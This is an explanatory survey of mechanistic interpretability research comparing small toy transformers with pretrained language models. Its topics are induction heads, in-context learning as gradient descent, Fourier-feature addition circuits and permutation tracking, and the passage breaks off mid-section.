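# Whether reasoners trained from scratch on toy tasks reveal how pretrained language models reason

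## What is being compared, and what would count as the same mechanism

Large language models solve mathematics problems, write programs and answer questions that take several steps of inference, but their developers design only the training process, not the computation it produces. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that computation by breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets the demanding standard that knowledge of the mechanism should let someone predict the network's behaviour or reach some other practical goal. This work is slow in a model with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so many researchers train a very small network on a puzzle, take it apart, and reason by analogy to the large one.

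Whether the analogy holds is disputed, and part of the dispute comes from people meaning different things by "the same mechanism".

### Three kinds of model

A toy reasoner is a small network trained from random weights on one multi-step synthetic task or one family of such tasks. The researcher writes the program that generates the data, so she knows every regularity the network could have learned.

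A small pretrained model given reinforcement learning is trained in two stages. The model, which has perhaps a few hundred million to several billion parameters, first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large, varied body of text. The result is called the base model. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes the kind of text that scored well more likely. Unlike the toy, this model has learned language from varied data, and it is far larger. It also has skills before reinforcement learning begins. This complicates any comparison, because a toy reasoner that can solve a puzzle learned to do so from that puzzle's data, while a pretrained model may have learned the same method from a textbook.

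Frontier reasoning models are the most capable current models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought (the intermediate steps before an answer). They are larger still, and their reinforcement learning covers many kinds of problem. Because they can store intermediate results in the written text, they may rely on different mechanisms. A trick that a toy model needs to hold three facts in its activations at once might be unnecessary in a model that can write the facts down. Developers also keep the weights of many of these models private, so outsiders can read the text but cannot intervene on the network. Extending a finding from an open 7-billion-parameter model to a frontier system therefore requires a second inference, on top of the one from the toy model.

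### Inside a transformer, and how researchers test it

The models here are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update them. Each layer normally has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a "query" at the current position, compares it with "keys" at that position and earlier ones, and brings over a mix of "values" weighted toward the best matches. The MLP then transforms each position's vector separately. Finally, the network converts the last position's final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The vectors computed along the way are called activations.

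A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some quantity from those activations. If it works, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes pick up correlations, not causes. To test whether the network relies on one of its parts, a researcher can ablate that part, replacing its output with zeros or with its average output, and check whether the behaviour suffers. Ablation can also mislead, since a second part that does similar work may mask the loss.

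In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early and learns to solve unseen ones much later. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, saw this consistently when they trained small networks, from 50 random starting points, to combine reorderings of five objects. In the run they analysed most closely, one piece of the solution appeared around epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and another around epoch 50,000.

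In reinforcement learning, an outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 65% with ten samples ($1 - 0.9^{10}$) and almost 100% with a hundred. Training that raises pass@1 but leaves pass@100 unchanged may therefore have made an existing solution more frequent without creating a new one.

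### Five levels of match

Two models can agree in any of these respects:

1. Behaviour: they give the same answers, and ideally make the same errors, on the same inputs.
2. Readable internal quantity: a probe, or direct inspection, finds the same variable in the activations of both.
3. Algorithm: both get from input to answer by the same sequence of operations.
4. Components confirmed by intervention: corresponding parts carry out those operations, and ablating or altering them has the corresponding effect in each model.
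5. Course of training: the parts form in the same order, with the same sudden or gradual onset.

Researchers don't always get these kinds of evidence in order. They sometimes have evidence about the course of training (the fifth kind) without evidence from intervention (the fourth), because training evidence is often easier to get.

Modular addition shows that two networks can match at one level of detail and differ at a finer one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. One network had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention, which mixed the two inputs in the same proportions whatever they were. Both learned the task from the same kind of data. Both also placed the numbers on circles in their internal vectors, like hours on a clock face, so a researcher who compared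 only these representations would have reported a match.

The network with ordinary attention uses the Clock algorithm, which turns the two input numbers, a and b, into angles and adds them, just as ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock. Its score for a candidate answer c follows $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, where w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle, and the score peaks when c is the right sum. The algorithm requires multiplying the coordinates of the two inputs together, which attention can do when its weights can vary with the input.

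With constant attention, the network averages the two points instead. On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoints of 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 5 and 8 all lie on one line through the centre, which represents the answer 1. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the regions around such lines look like slices. Unlike the Clock, it has a weakness when two numbers sit opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre, which doesn't identify an answer. The score therefore includes an extra factor, $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, which shrinks as the numbers approach opposite sides. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

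The two networks behave the same way and match in an internal quantity that can be read out, but they use different algorithms. Networks that share an algorithm can also differ in how they carry it out. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks always used one general algorithm, representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices, but which matrices a network learned, how many, and in what order varied from one random start to the next.

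### Induction heads

The best-known toy finding that has been extended to large models concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to use material in its prompt to predict better, with no change to its weights. Researchers at Anthropic first found the relevant circuit in two-layer transformers with attention but no MLP layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for it in 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

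The circuit completes the pattern A B … A with B. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" has occurred once in a text and "Mrs" has just occurred again. A head in an earlier layer has already stored, at the position of "Dursley", the information that the preceding token was "Mrs". A head in a later layer, the induction head proper, attends to positions where this stored information matches the current token. It therefore attends to "Dursley" and raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training. Researchers therefore detect induction heads by feeding in a random sequence twice and checking whether a head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's score. Since the circuit needs one head to use another's output, an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form it.

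Induction heads appeared abruptly in every model with more than one layer, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the drop in the models' prediction error from the 50th token of a text to the 500th grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models developed this larger drop too. Ablating induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all of the drop.

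The researchers had no ablations for the full-scale models, which they matched to the toy model by behaviour and course of training. They therefore graded their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large ones. They also saw signs that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, reaches the same completion by another route, in which the earlier head copies the position of the previous A and the later head moves one place along. Neel Nanda, a co-author, said on the podcast AXRP that whether such insights hold at a different scale is an empirical question with little data so far, and cited induction heads as the main data available.

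Later ablations support the narrow claim that induction heads predict patterned sequences, but weaken the broader claim that they account for most in-context learning in large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off induction heads reduced prediction of synthetic token sequences to chance in pretrained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and severely damaged a 3-billion-parameter model, while switching off as many other heads did little. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 pretrained models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters on few-shot tasks, where the prompt shows ten worked examples and then a new case. Performance depended mainly on "function vector" heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. When Yin and Steinhardt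 spared the heads that scored highly as function vector heads, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as much harm as ablating random ones.

Much of the conflict is over what to measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th, and on that measure induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models. On few-shot accuracy, the two kinds of head had similar effects in the smallest model, but function vector heads mattered increasingly more than induction heads as the models grew. Many function vector heads had started as induction heads earlier in training, so the toy mechanism may be a stage in the development of one that a two-layer network never reaches.

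A model can have visible induction heads without relying on them. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters on natural text, and trained others with the same computing budget on text interspersed with short copying exercises. The exercises raised induction-head activity but not the models' reliance on it, since removing the strongest induction heads did the most relative damage in the models trained only on natural text. This is a good reason to keep levels two and four apart.

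### In-context learning as gradient descent

A second account of in-context learning began with transformers that were never trained on language. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), every training prompt is a new regression problem. The researchers draw a hidden weight vector w at random, list inputs $x_i$ with their answers $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, and train the transformer to predict the answer for a new input x.

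von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one simplified attention layer can solve such problems by a step of gradient descent, the same procedure that trains neural networks: adjust the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error. Start from weights of zero, take one step of size η on N examples, and the prediction for x is

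$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

This also describes attention. The new input x is the query, each $x_i$ is a key, each $y_i$ is a value, and the layer adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match the query. This simplified layer leaves out softmax, the operation that normalises attention weights. When von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer, it arrived at weights equivalent to the ones they had constructed by hand. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that the gradient step is the best solution available to one layer of this kind on linear regression.

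Within the toy setting, then, the account is about as well supported as such accounts get. It fits standard transformers less neatly, even on linear regression. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained them on that task in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, and a 16-layer model agreed most closely with ordinary least squares, the exact solution, rather than with a single gradient step. The best-fitting algorithm changed with the network's depth and the noise in the data. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain "a limited part of a complex process", though they also conjectured that in-context learning in language models arises through similar mechanisms.

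Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, disputed that last step. A transformer can carry out gradient descent for some choice of weights, but training on natural text need not produce those weights. The toy networks were trained only on in-context regression, whereas a language model's training text contains no such exercises. Shen and colleagues also noted that shuffling the examples in a prompt changes a language model's predictions considerably, while shuffling makes no difference to ordinary gradient descent, which averages over all the examples. Finally, they compared fine-tuning LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model, on a set of examples with placing the same examples in its prompt. The next tokens favoured by the two procedures overlapped less than those favoured by two prompts with the examples in different orders.

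These objections are not equally strong. Shen and colleagues also argued that the hand-built weight matrices are more than 99.99% zeros in places, while LLaMA's have far fewer. But von Oswald and colleagues require only that certain *products* of matrices match their construction, and matrices with few zeros can have a product that is mostly zeros. The order argument does rule out exact equivalence with ordinary gradient descent, but not an approximate version running on some small internal model. Shen and colleagues could test only a few candidates for where that model might sit, and they concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". No one in this exchange showed that the toy regression model and a language model use the same algorithm, let alone the same components.

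### Two expectations

A disagreement about what training does underlies both histories. One side expects training to favour the same solutions in small and large models, because gradient descent and the transformer architecture make some computations easier to learn than others, and a computation that is both useful and easy to learn should appear in models of any size. Olsson and colleagues reasoned similarly that, since their measurements varied smoothly from small models to large ones, a shared mechanism was the simplest explanation. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the view, in which models trained in similar ways contain the same features and circuits, from a weak form, in which they share underlying principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. Their own networks provided evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

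The other side expects the solution to depend on the data. A network trained on a single puzzle can devote all its capacity to that puzzle's regularities, including ones that exist only because a short program generated the examples. Training on text favors components that serve many purposes, and text offers several ways to reach the same answer. On this view, a toy model may reveal a real mechanism that a language model doesn't need, or that it learns and later replaces, as the evidence on function vector heads suggests. Chughtai and colleagues argue that if solutions generally depend on the data in this way, the field should put its effort into automated methods that work directly on large models.

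A difference between a toy and a pretrained model does not by itself show that a toy finding is an artefact of narrow data. Models trained on the same addition task learned either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, and changing the attention was enough to switch between them. Toy and language models differ in architecture, size and training objective as well as in data, so attributing a finding to narrow data requires varying the data, holding the rest fixed, and checking that the finding disappears or changes.

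## Addition: periodic number features in toy and pretrained models

Addition is the task where researchers have come closest to running that comparison. They have reverse-engineered toy networks that add, found similar features in pretrained models, and then trained new networks under altered conditions to learn where the features come from.

### Modular addition in a one-layer transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised those early and solved nearly all the others after about 10,000 epochs, an instance of grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out the network's algorithm from its weights and activations. Zhong and colleagues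 later named this algorithm the Clock.

It begins in the embedding table, which holds the starting vector for each token. For a few whole numbers k, the table turns the input a into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and does the same for b. These are the coordinates of a point on the Clock's circle, and k sets how many times the sequence 0 to 112 winds around it. Write α for the angle $w_k a$ and β for the angle $w_k b$. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points using the school identities for the sum of two angles:

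$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

The remainder comes free, because adding 113 to a number turns its angle through k whole circles and leaves the point where it was. To score a candidate answer c, whose angle is $\gamma = w_k c$, the output weights use one more identity:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma$$

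For each c, $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$ are constants, so this step only has to multiply by them and add. The result is largest when c is the correct remainder.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, each unit is a turn of about 51.4 degrees, so 5 becomes the point (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43), writing the cosine first. The identities give a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22, and a sine of about 0.97. That is the point for 2. The candidates then score as follows, with a second frequency, k = 2, added in the last row:

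| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score, k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but adding a second widens its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The extra frequencies matter much more with 113 candidates. A wrong answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14, almost as much as the right one, but −0.99 at k = 35. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and each scores different wrong answers almost as high as the right one.

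A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Interventions on the logits also support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the error considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Few networks have been explained so completely. Nanda and colleagues were cautious about extending the approach to larger models, because the analysis took a great deal of manual work and larger models use more circuits on harder tasks. The details vary even among toy networks. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer networks without attention learned all the distinct frequencies available, about half as many as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers learned far fewer.

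### Ordinary addition, with and without pretraining

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that pretrained models put numbers on circles to do ordinary addition. There is no obvious reason for a network to do this, since ordinary addition has no wraparound.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a pretrained model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It answered 99.74% of unseen questions correctly. They converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into scores for all possible numbers, and many of these scores rose and fell at regular intervals along the number line. When the answer was 108, for instance, one MLP layer raised the score of every even number. The strongest short periods were around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A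 component that repeats with period 10 contributes equally to the scores of 8, 18 and 108, so it carries information about the last digit. These periodic components are called Fourier features, after the mathematics of splitting a pattern into waves.

Long and short waves have different roles. A wave with period 520 has one broad peak, which can favour numbers near 108 but hardly separates 108 from 107. A wave with period 2 separates those two easily but has the same value at 108 and 208. When Zhou and colleagues filtered the short-period waves out of the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78%, and every error was under 6. When they filtered the long-period waves out of the MLP layers, accuracy fell to 36%, and the model missed by 10, 50 or 100 while still getting the last digit right. The waves are therefore part of the computation, at least in this fine-tuned model.

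Zhou and colleagues also found the same periods in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion), which they only prompted with four worked examples. This suggests that fine-tuning did not create the features. They could not inspect the weights of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the evidence for those models is behavioural. Every error was a multiple of 10, which would happen if a model got the last digit from short-period waves and sometimes misjudged the magnitude, though other mechanisms could produce the same errors.

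GPT-2-XL trained from random weights on the same addition questions reached 94.44% accuracy. Neither its embeddings nor its layer outputs had prominent short-period waves. It had learned to estimate the size of the answer without working out the last digit separately, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model, GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters. It reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained on addition from scratch. They then repeated the training, changing only the token embeddings, which they took from a pretrained model and froze. All other weights still started out random. The model learned faster and reached 100% accuracy across five random seeds.

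This is a controlled test because both runs used the same architecture, addition problems and training objective. In both, the attention and MLP layers learned from addition problems alone, and they succeeded fully only with the pretrained number embeddings. So at this size, pretraining supplies a way of representing numbers, and the model can learn the rest of the circuit afterwards. The test doesn't establish that the periodic part of the embeddings helped, because the swap brought in the whole table, including whatever it encodes about magnitude. Swapping in a table with only the short waves removed would separate the two effects.

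Together with the modular result, this finding is a problem for choosing toy tasks by their resemblance to the real one. A researcher in 2023 who trained a network on ordinary addition to predict how GPT-J adds 15 and 93 would have seen no periodic features and guessed wrong. She would have made a better prediction by studying addition modulo 113, even though that task rarely comes up for GPT-J.

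### Where the periods come from

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same lead authors, qualifies that work. They trained transformers of about 300 million parameters from scratch on two kinds of addition. In the three-digit version, each number and each sum fitted into a single token, as in the earlier experiments. Results depended on the random seed and the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights). One optimizer produced waves at periods unrelated to decimal digits. The other led to a general solution from one seed but never from the second. Probes for a number's remainder on division by 2, 5 or 10 stayed near chance.

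In the nine-digit version, both optimizers produced sharp waves at the expected periods and the same probes were near perfect.

Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the tokenizer, which splits long numbers into blocks of three digits. To add 123,456 and 654,700, the model must produce 156 as its last block, because 456 + 700 is 1,156 and the thousand carries over. This step is addition modulo 1,000, so adding long numbers includes modular addition, the task that Nanda and colleagues chose. By contrast, three-digit addition with sums below 1,000 never wraps around and can be solved in several ways.

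The two versions also differ in how much data they provide. There are only about 500,000 three-digit problems, and the models went through them roughly a thousand times. A further experiment suggests that the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. In six-digit addition written in base 15, the probes could recover remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, where distinct problems are just as plentiful, the waves had arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues argue that the bases differ because arithmetic modulo 10 or 15 splits into two smaller independent problems (modulo 2 and 5, or 3 and 5), while arithmetic modulo 16 doesn't.

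Zhou and colleagues' scratch-trained model therefore seems to have lacked periodic features because it was trained only on short numbers, more than because toy reasoners generally can't learn them. With only two seeds per optimizer, the exact pattern in the three-digit case deserves less weight than the contrast with nine digits.

Pretrained models acquire their number features in yet another way, and Fu and colleagues warn that periodic waves in number embeddings don't guarantee that a linear probe can recover remainders from them. They trained models on 10 billion tokens of web text, then tested whether the embeddings had prominent waves at periods 2, 5 and 10, and whether a linear probe could read off the remainder when a number is divided by each period. Every model had the waves. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave at period 10 than the transformer did, yet probes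 of its embeddings did no better than chance. The counts of each number in the text itself also have peaks at these periods, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

A prominent wave can still be useless to a linear probe because it reflects only the average position of the numbers that share a last digit. If the numbers within each group are scattered widely enough, the groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them. Fu and colleagues prove that a linear probe needs some power at a period to succeed at that period, but that no amount of power guarantees success.

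To find what makes the features usable, they altered the training text. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect classification is 100, the transformer's last-digit probe scored 85 with normal text. Redrawing every number at random according to its overall frequency preserved the periodic features but reduced the probe to chance. When numbers were moved from one text into another, so that they no longer fitted the words around them, the score was 29. When the words were kept but each stretch of text could contain only one number, it was 45. Usable number features thus come from how numbers occur together with both words and other numbers.

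This weakens any conclusion that rests on a spectrum alone, and Fu and colleagues say both Nanda's and Zhou's work drew such conclusions. The criticism seems too broad for Nanda's toy model and the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, because the researchers removed waves from those models and measured how much performance dropped. It applies better to Zhou and colleagues' survey of embeddings in other pretrained models. But that survey also holds up reasonably well, because Fu and colleagues trained near-perfect probes on models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

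The modular toy and pretrained models share a kind of feature, but for different reasons. The toy's numbers lie on circles because its task wraps around at 113, while a pretrained model's do so because of patterns in decimal text. The periods therefore differ too. A frequency of k = 14 in the toy repeats about every 8.07 numbers, a period that doesn't fit base 10. In Fu and colleagues' language model, the waves and the probe scores grew smoothly and together during training, without anything like the late jump in test accuracy that Nanda and colleagues saw in the toy. Grokking in the toy would therefore have been a misleading guide to how pretrained models learn addition.

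### Helix, heuristics and lookup tables

Toy and pretrained models that share a feature match at the second level. It is harder to establish whether pretrained models also use the toy model's algorithm on that feature, and three groups have described what the pretrained models do in rather different terms.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, come closest to claiming that pretrained models use the toy model's algorithm. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers below 100 without fine-tuning. They modelled the activations for a number a as a combination of nine quantities, which are a itself and a cosine and a sine at each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together these form a helix, because the linear term grows with a while each cosine and sine pair moves around a circle as the digits repeat.

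To test whether the models use this structure, the paper ran a prompt with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activations with the fitted helix for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, the helix raised it by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activations and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix for the sum a + b also fitted well at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The paper also found that in GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits for the answer.

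Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they acknowledge that they did not isolate how the MLPs turn the helices for the two addends into a helix for the sum. They only hypothesise that the MLPs use trigonometric identities. Since the Clock and the Pizza both start from numbers on circles and differ in how they combine them, the evidence that the model computes a helix for the sum is much stronger than the evidence that it uses the Clock to do so. They also found the sum helix less influential in Llama than in the other two models, and acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods.

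Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as Llama-3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and concluded that no single algorithm explains their arithmetic. They replaced the activation of one part of a model at a time with its activation on a different problem and checked how the answer changed. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Many of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was active on subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, several such rules each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest. An automated procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable type of rule. Nikankin and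 colleagues call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics". They regard Fourier features as only a part of it, and object that Zhou and colleagues had studied a model fine-tuned on arithmetic.

Anthropic's Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied circuit tracing to the production model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The method breaks the model's activations into features, each of which corresponds to an interpretable concept, and links them into a circuit. Willison (2025) describes the result as an attribution graph, which follows the intermediate steps from one prompt to its output. According to a review of the paper by the blogger ht0324, the features for addition resembled entries in a lookup table. One was active when the two inputs ended in 6 and 9, and promoted outputs that end in 5. This is weaker evidence about addition in general than an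 ablation across thousands of sums, because the method traces one prompt at a time and, as Anthropic notes, reveals only part of what happens. It is useful here because it covers a commercial model whose weights outsiders can't examine.

The three accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The lookup entry for 6 and 9 ignores the tens digits, so it is one cell of a table for addition modulo 10, and the model must get the size of the answer from somewhere else. Zhou and colleagues found the same division between short and long waves. A neuron that responds when the answer lies between 150 and 180 can be read as part of a long wave, just as a neuron that responds to even answers is part of a wave with period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J respond periodically to a, b and a + b, mostly at the periods of the helix. One group therefore described the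 space in which the numbers lie, while another described single neurons that read from it and write to it.

The two accounts still disagree somewhat after that translation. If the rules are independent, as Nikankin and colleagues hold, a model should fail on sums that too few of its rules happen to cover. If the neurons at each period work together to turn an angle, their individual rules are incidental and the group should work for any pair of numbers in range. Deciding between these views requires an account of what a whole group of neurons computes. An account of this kind appeared in 2026, but only for a single model.

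### Months, weekdays and hours

"What month is six months after August?" is a question in addition modulo 12, and language models represent the months on a circle, so it is a natural place to look for the toy model's algorithm in a pretrained model. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and then converts 14 into February.

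They established this by moving activations between prompts. When they took the layer 18 activations for "6+8=", restricted to the directions that carry the sum, and put them into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". On month questions, this worked about as often as the model answers correctly on its own. In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" made the model complete an ordinary sum with 14, or sometimes 114, but never with the name of a month. The intermediate sum was often right even when the final answer was wrong. On questions the model got wrong, the transplanted activations yielded the correct sum in 63% of trials (for twenty months after October, the correct sum is 30). The circle of months was not detectable at the final position until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition was over.

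The addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the directions that encode the sum at its period. Within a group, each neuron contributes a vector, and these add up to a vector that points at the correct angle. When the problem is to find the time four hours after 18:00, for example, the period-10 group points to 2 and the period-2 group points to "even", which are both correct for 22.

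One of the two period-2 neurons responds when an even number and an odd number add to an odd one. Nikankin and colleagues could fairly list this as a heuristic, but the neuron is also half of a Fourier feature. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just those two neurons, probability moved from the right answer to its immediate neighbours. The individual rules exist, but here they are organised by period, and the same neurons serve months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, which is more systematic than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests.

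Feucht and colleagues also narrow the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left. The angle identities require the network to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Each of Llama's MLP neurons multiplies two signals. On the cyclic questions, in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one signal depended on the starting month, day or hour and the other on the number to be added. Feucht and colleagues hypothesise that this split lets the model combine the two inputs. On plain sums, though, both signals in every neuron depended on both numbers, so the evidence that the model uses the exact identities is still incomplete.

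Llama most closely resembles Nanda and colleagues' toy model at this level of detail. In the toy, 433 of the 512 MLP neurons each closely followed a single frequency, and the neurons for a given frequency affected only the matching waves in the answer scores. Removing a frequency from the toy, or a period from Llama, takes away the corresponding share of the answer's precision. Interventions confirmed the matching components for this part of the computation, but in only one pretrained model, and Feucht and colleagues caution that the neurons they found may not generalise to others. The full procedures differ, because the toy adds and takes the remainder in one operation, while Llama performs ordinary decimal addition and leaves the remainder for later. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the later layers turn 14 into February, the step where any arithmetic with a period of 12 would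 have to happen.

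## Tracking shuffled objects: the same two algorithms with and without pretraining

Unlike addition, shuffling usually gives a different result if the steps are reordered, so a network that tracks shuffled objects has to combine many steps in the right sequence. A transformer has to do this in a fixed number of layers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained both pretrained and randomly initialised models on this task and asked whether they solved it the same way.

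Each input token names one rearrangement, and the model must give the order of the objects after every one. Here is a sequence of four, starting from A B C:

| Step | Rearrangement | Swaps it takes | Order afterwards | Parity so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the first two | 1 | B A C | odd |
| 2 | Move everything one place right, the last to the front | 2 | C B A | odd |
| 3 | Swap the last two | 1 | C A B | even |
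| 4 | Swap the first two | 1 | A C B | odd |

Any rearrangement (or permutation) can be built from swaps of two objects, and its parity is even or odd depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. When rearrangements are applied in sequence, their parities add. Counting the three odd rearrangements in the table is therefore enough to show that the final order is odd, which narrows the six possible orders to A C B, B A C and C B A.

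With five or more objects, the task is hard in the sense that many other tracking problems, such as simulating a finite-state machine or evaluating a Boolean expression, can be converted into it. This makes it a good test of what a network can compute, but it doesn't mean that a language model converts those other problems into shuffles.

### Four candidate algorithms

A *sequential* algorithm applies one rearrangement per layer, so 100 rearrangements need about 100 layers.

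A *parallel* algorithm needs the same number of layers however long the sequence is. One exists for three objects, because a parity and a count modulo 3 are enough to identify the order. For five objects, a standard conjecture in complexity theory implies that no such algorithm exists.

The *associative* algorithm works because two rearrangements can be merged into one, whatever order the objects are in. In the table, steps 1 and 2 together swap the outer two objects, and steps 3 and 4 together move everything one place right. Applying these merged rearrangements to A B C gives C B A and then A C B, the correct answer. The first layer merges neighbouring pairs, the next merges pairs of pairs, and after layer $l$ each position holds the combined effect of the last $2^l$ rearrangements. Four rearrangements therefore take two layers, and 100 take seven, since $2^7 = 128$.

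In the *parity-associative* algorithm, the network first works out the parity in a few early layers, which only requires counting the odd rearrangements. It then finds the right order among those with that parity by merging, as in the associative algorithm.

Li and colleagues looked for these algorithms with probes for the order and the parity, and with an intervention called prefix patching. They ran a sequence, then ran it again with only the first rearrangement changed. At one layer of the second run, they restored the original activations from the start of the sequence up to a chosen position. If the original answer came back, the information about the first rearrangement was still somewhere in the restored stretch. If it didn't, that information had already moved further along. Each algorithm predicts a different pattern:

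| Algorithm | Layers for 100 rearrangements | Positions where a probe can read the order | Stretch that must be restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | about 100 | grow by one per layer | grows by one position per layer |
| Parallel | a fixed number | all, after a fixed number of layers | short at first, then the whole sequence |
| Associative | 7 | double with each layer | doubles with each layer |
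| Parity-associative | about 7, with parity ready after a few | double with each layer, but parity is readable everywhere early on | doubles if the two answers share a parity, otherwise roughly as in the parallel case |

### What the models learned

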